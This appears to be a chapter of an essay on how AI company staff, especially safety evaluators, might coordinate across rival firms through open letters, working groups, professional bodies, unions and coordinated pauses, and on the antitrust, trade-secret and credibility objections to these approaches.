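Other contractors continued Project Maven after Google left, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. By April 2026 its staff were objecting to classified military work. Employees who win a promise from one company can lose it once the company's leaders or customers change, and in the meantime a rival may take the work.

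Early in 2026 some employees tried to deal with the second problem. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to resist the pressure (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). A refusal by all three companies would have been much harder for the Pentagon to get around than Google's refusal in 2018.

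### Working groups, professional bodies and unions

Most cooperation between safety staff gets less attention. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large developers fund, helps its members share information about threats and weaknesses.

A working group of evaluators could have helped our evaluator in her first launch week. She didn't know whether the rival's model had the same fault, so she couldn't tell how much good a delay would do. Suppose evaluators at four companies agree on a test for multi-message attacks and each runs it on their own unreleased model. They send the results to an outside body, which tells them only how many models failed. If only hers failed, she has a strong argument for delay. If all four failed, she can tell the executive that rivals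 need to fix the same fault.

A professional body could help answer the argument that someone less careful would take an AI evaluator's job. When an engineer refuses to approve an unsafe bridge, a replacement who approves it can lose their licence. AI evaluators aren't licensed, so their replacements don't face that risk. Agreeing on a minimum set of tests would be a start, although a company could ignore them until a law or a large customer required them.

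Unions are better placed to deal with working conditions. US labour law protects employees who act together over pay, hours and conditions. It excludes supervisors, and its protection is less clear for protests over a product's effects on the world. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, represents a small minority of Google's workforce. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join a union, partly over military contracts.

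Ordinary working conditions can also affect releases. The six evaluators had 90 person-days of tests to run and only 60 available, so they had to leave some tests out or ask for more time. If one refuses to work weekends, the other five do more, but if all six refuse, the executive has to move the date or sign off on releasing without the missing tests.

### Competition law and trade secrets

The most direct solution, an agreement between rival companies to delay their models, is legally risky. It would be an agreement to supply less to customers, which is highly suspect under US antitrust law. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* (2025), also covers information sharing between rivals and surveys reforms such as legal safe harbours for safety work.

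Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected this justification.

American courts generally let competitors lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. A request to the government, like the one in July, is therefore much safer legally than a private agreement between companies. But staff who make such a request depend on a government that may refuse it.

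An evaluator's legal risk depends on what she tells her counterpart at a rival company. She can usually discuss a published test safely, but an unreleased model's result is probably a trade secret, so she needs permission to share it. She may also create a problem under competition law if she reveals her company's launch date, or if the two agree that both will recommend a two-week delay. A working group should have a lawyer approve its agenda, and an outside body should handle any confidential results.

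*Coordinated Pausing* describes a more ambitious arrangement, in which a developer pauses the relevant work when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. In one version, a single auditor tests all the companies' models. METR now works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's assessors, so it could perhaps do something similar, but its current agreements probably don't allow it to tell one company about the other's faults.

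### Objections

Signing a letter may relieve the people who sign it without changing anything else. *The Nature of Slacktivism* (Kristofferson, White and Peloza, 2014) found that people who gave a charity token support in public tended to help less afterwards than people who gave it in private. For example, passers-by who received a poppy to wear later gave less than those who received one in an envelope. Signing a statement that your employer might dislike is a bigger step than wearing a poppy, but signatories can still ask themselves what they have done since. Someone who has done nothing could start by joining a working group.

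Nate Soares thinks the July statement was too mild. He argues that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and its engineers wouldn't begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. He is right that the wording understates what many signatories believe. But many of the senior signatories would probably not have signed a blunter text, and the statement's value as common knowledge depends on who signed it.

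Companies could also endorse the statement without giving anything up, because it required nothing of them. OpenAI began releasing Astra five weeks later. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that heavy regulation would crush smaller competitors.

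The Code preserves a post from Anthropic's side replying that the company tries to support rules that exempt small developers. Under Anthropic's preferred form of pacing, development of the best models would slow while others could catch up. That would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but it depends on legislation that doesn't exist yet. Giving METR the right to publish criticism is a better sign of commitment, because Anthropic has already done it.

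Staff with large shareholdings may also be poor representatives of the public. They could gain from rules that protect their company's lead and lose a fortune if a slowdown hurt its share price. They also knowingly took jobs building the technology, a choice most people will never have. Some signatories seemed aware of this. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes, not individual companies, to set the pace. Anyone who takes that view has to accept that an elected government may say no, as Trump did, and that they would then need to try to persuade voters.

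People whose pay doesn't depend on a company's shares can make the same case and arouse less suspicion. Burnham based his warning on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by the institute's directors. They were highly uncertain, but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

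Two officials who had the prime minister's attention may have influenced him more than a thousand signatures did the White House. But the institute depends on companies for access to their models. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government replied that Anthropic and the institute still worked closely together, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's Astra before its release.
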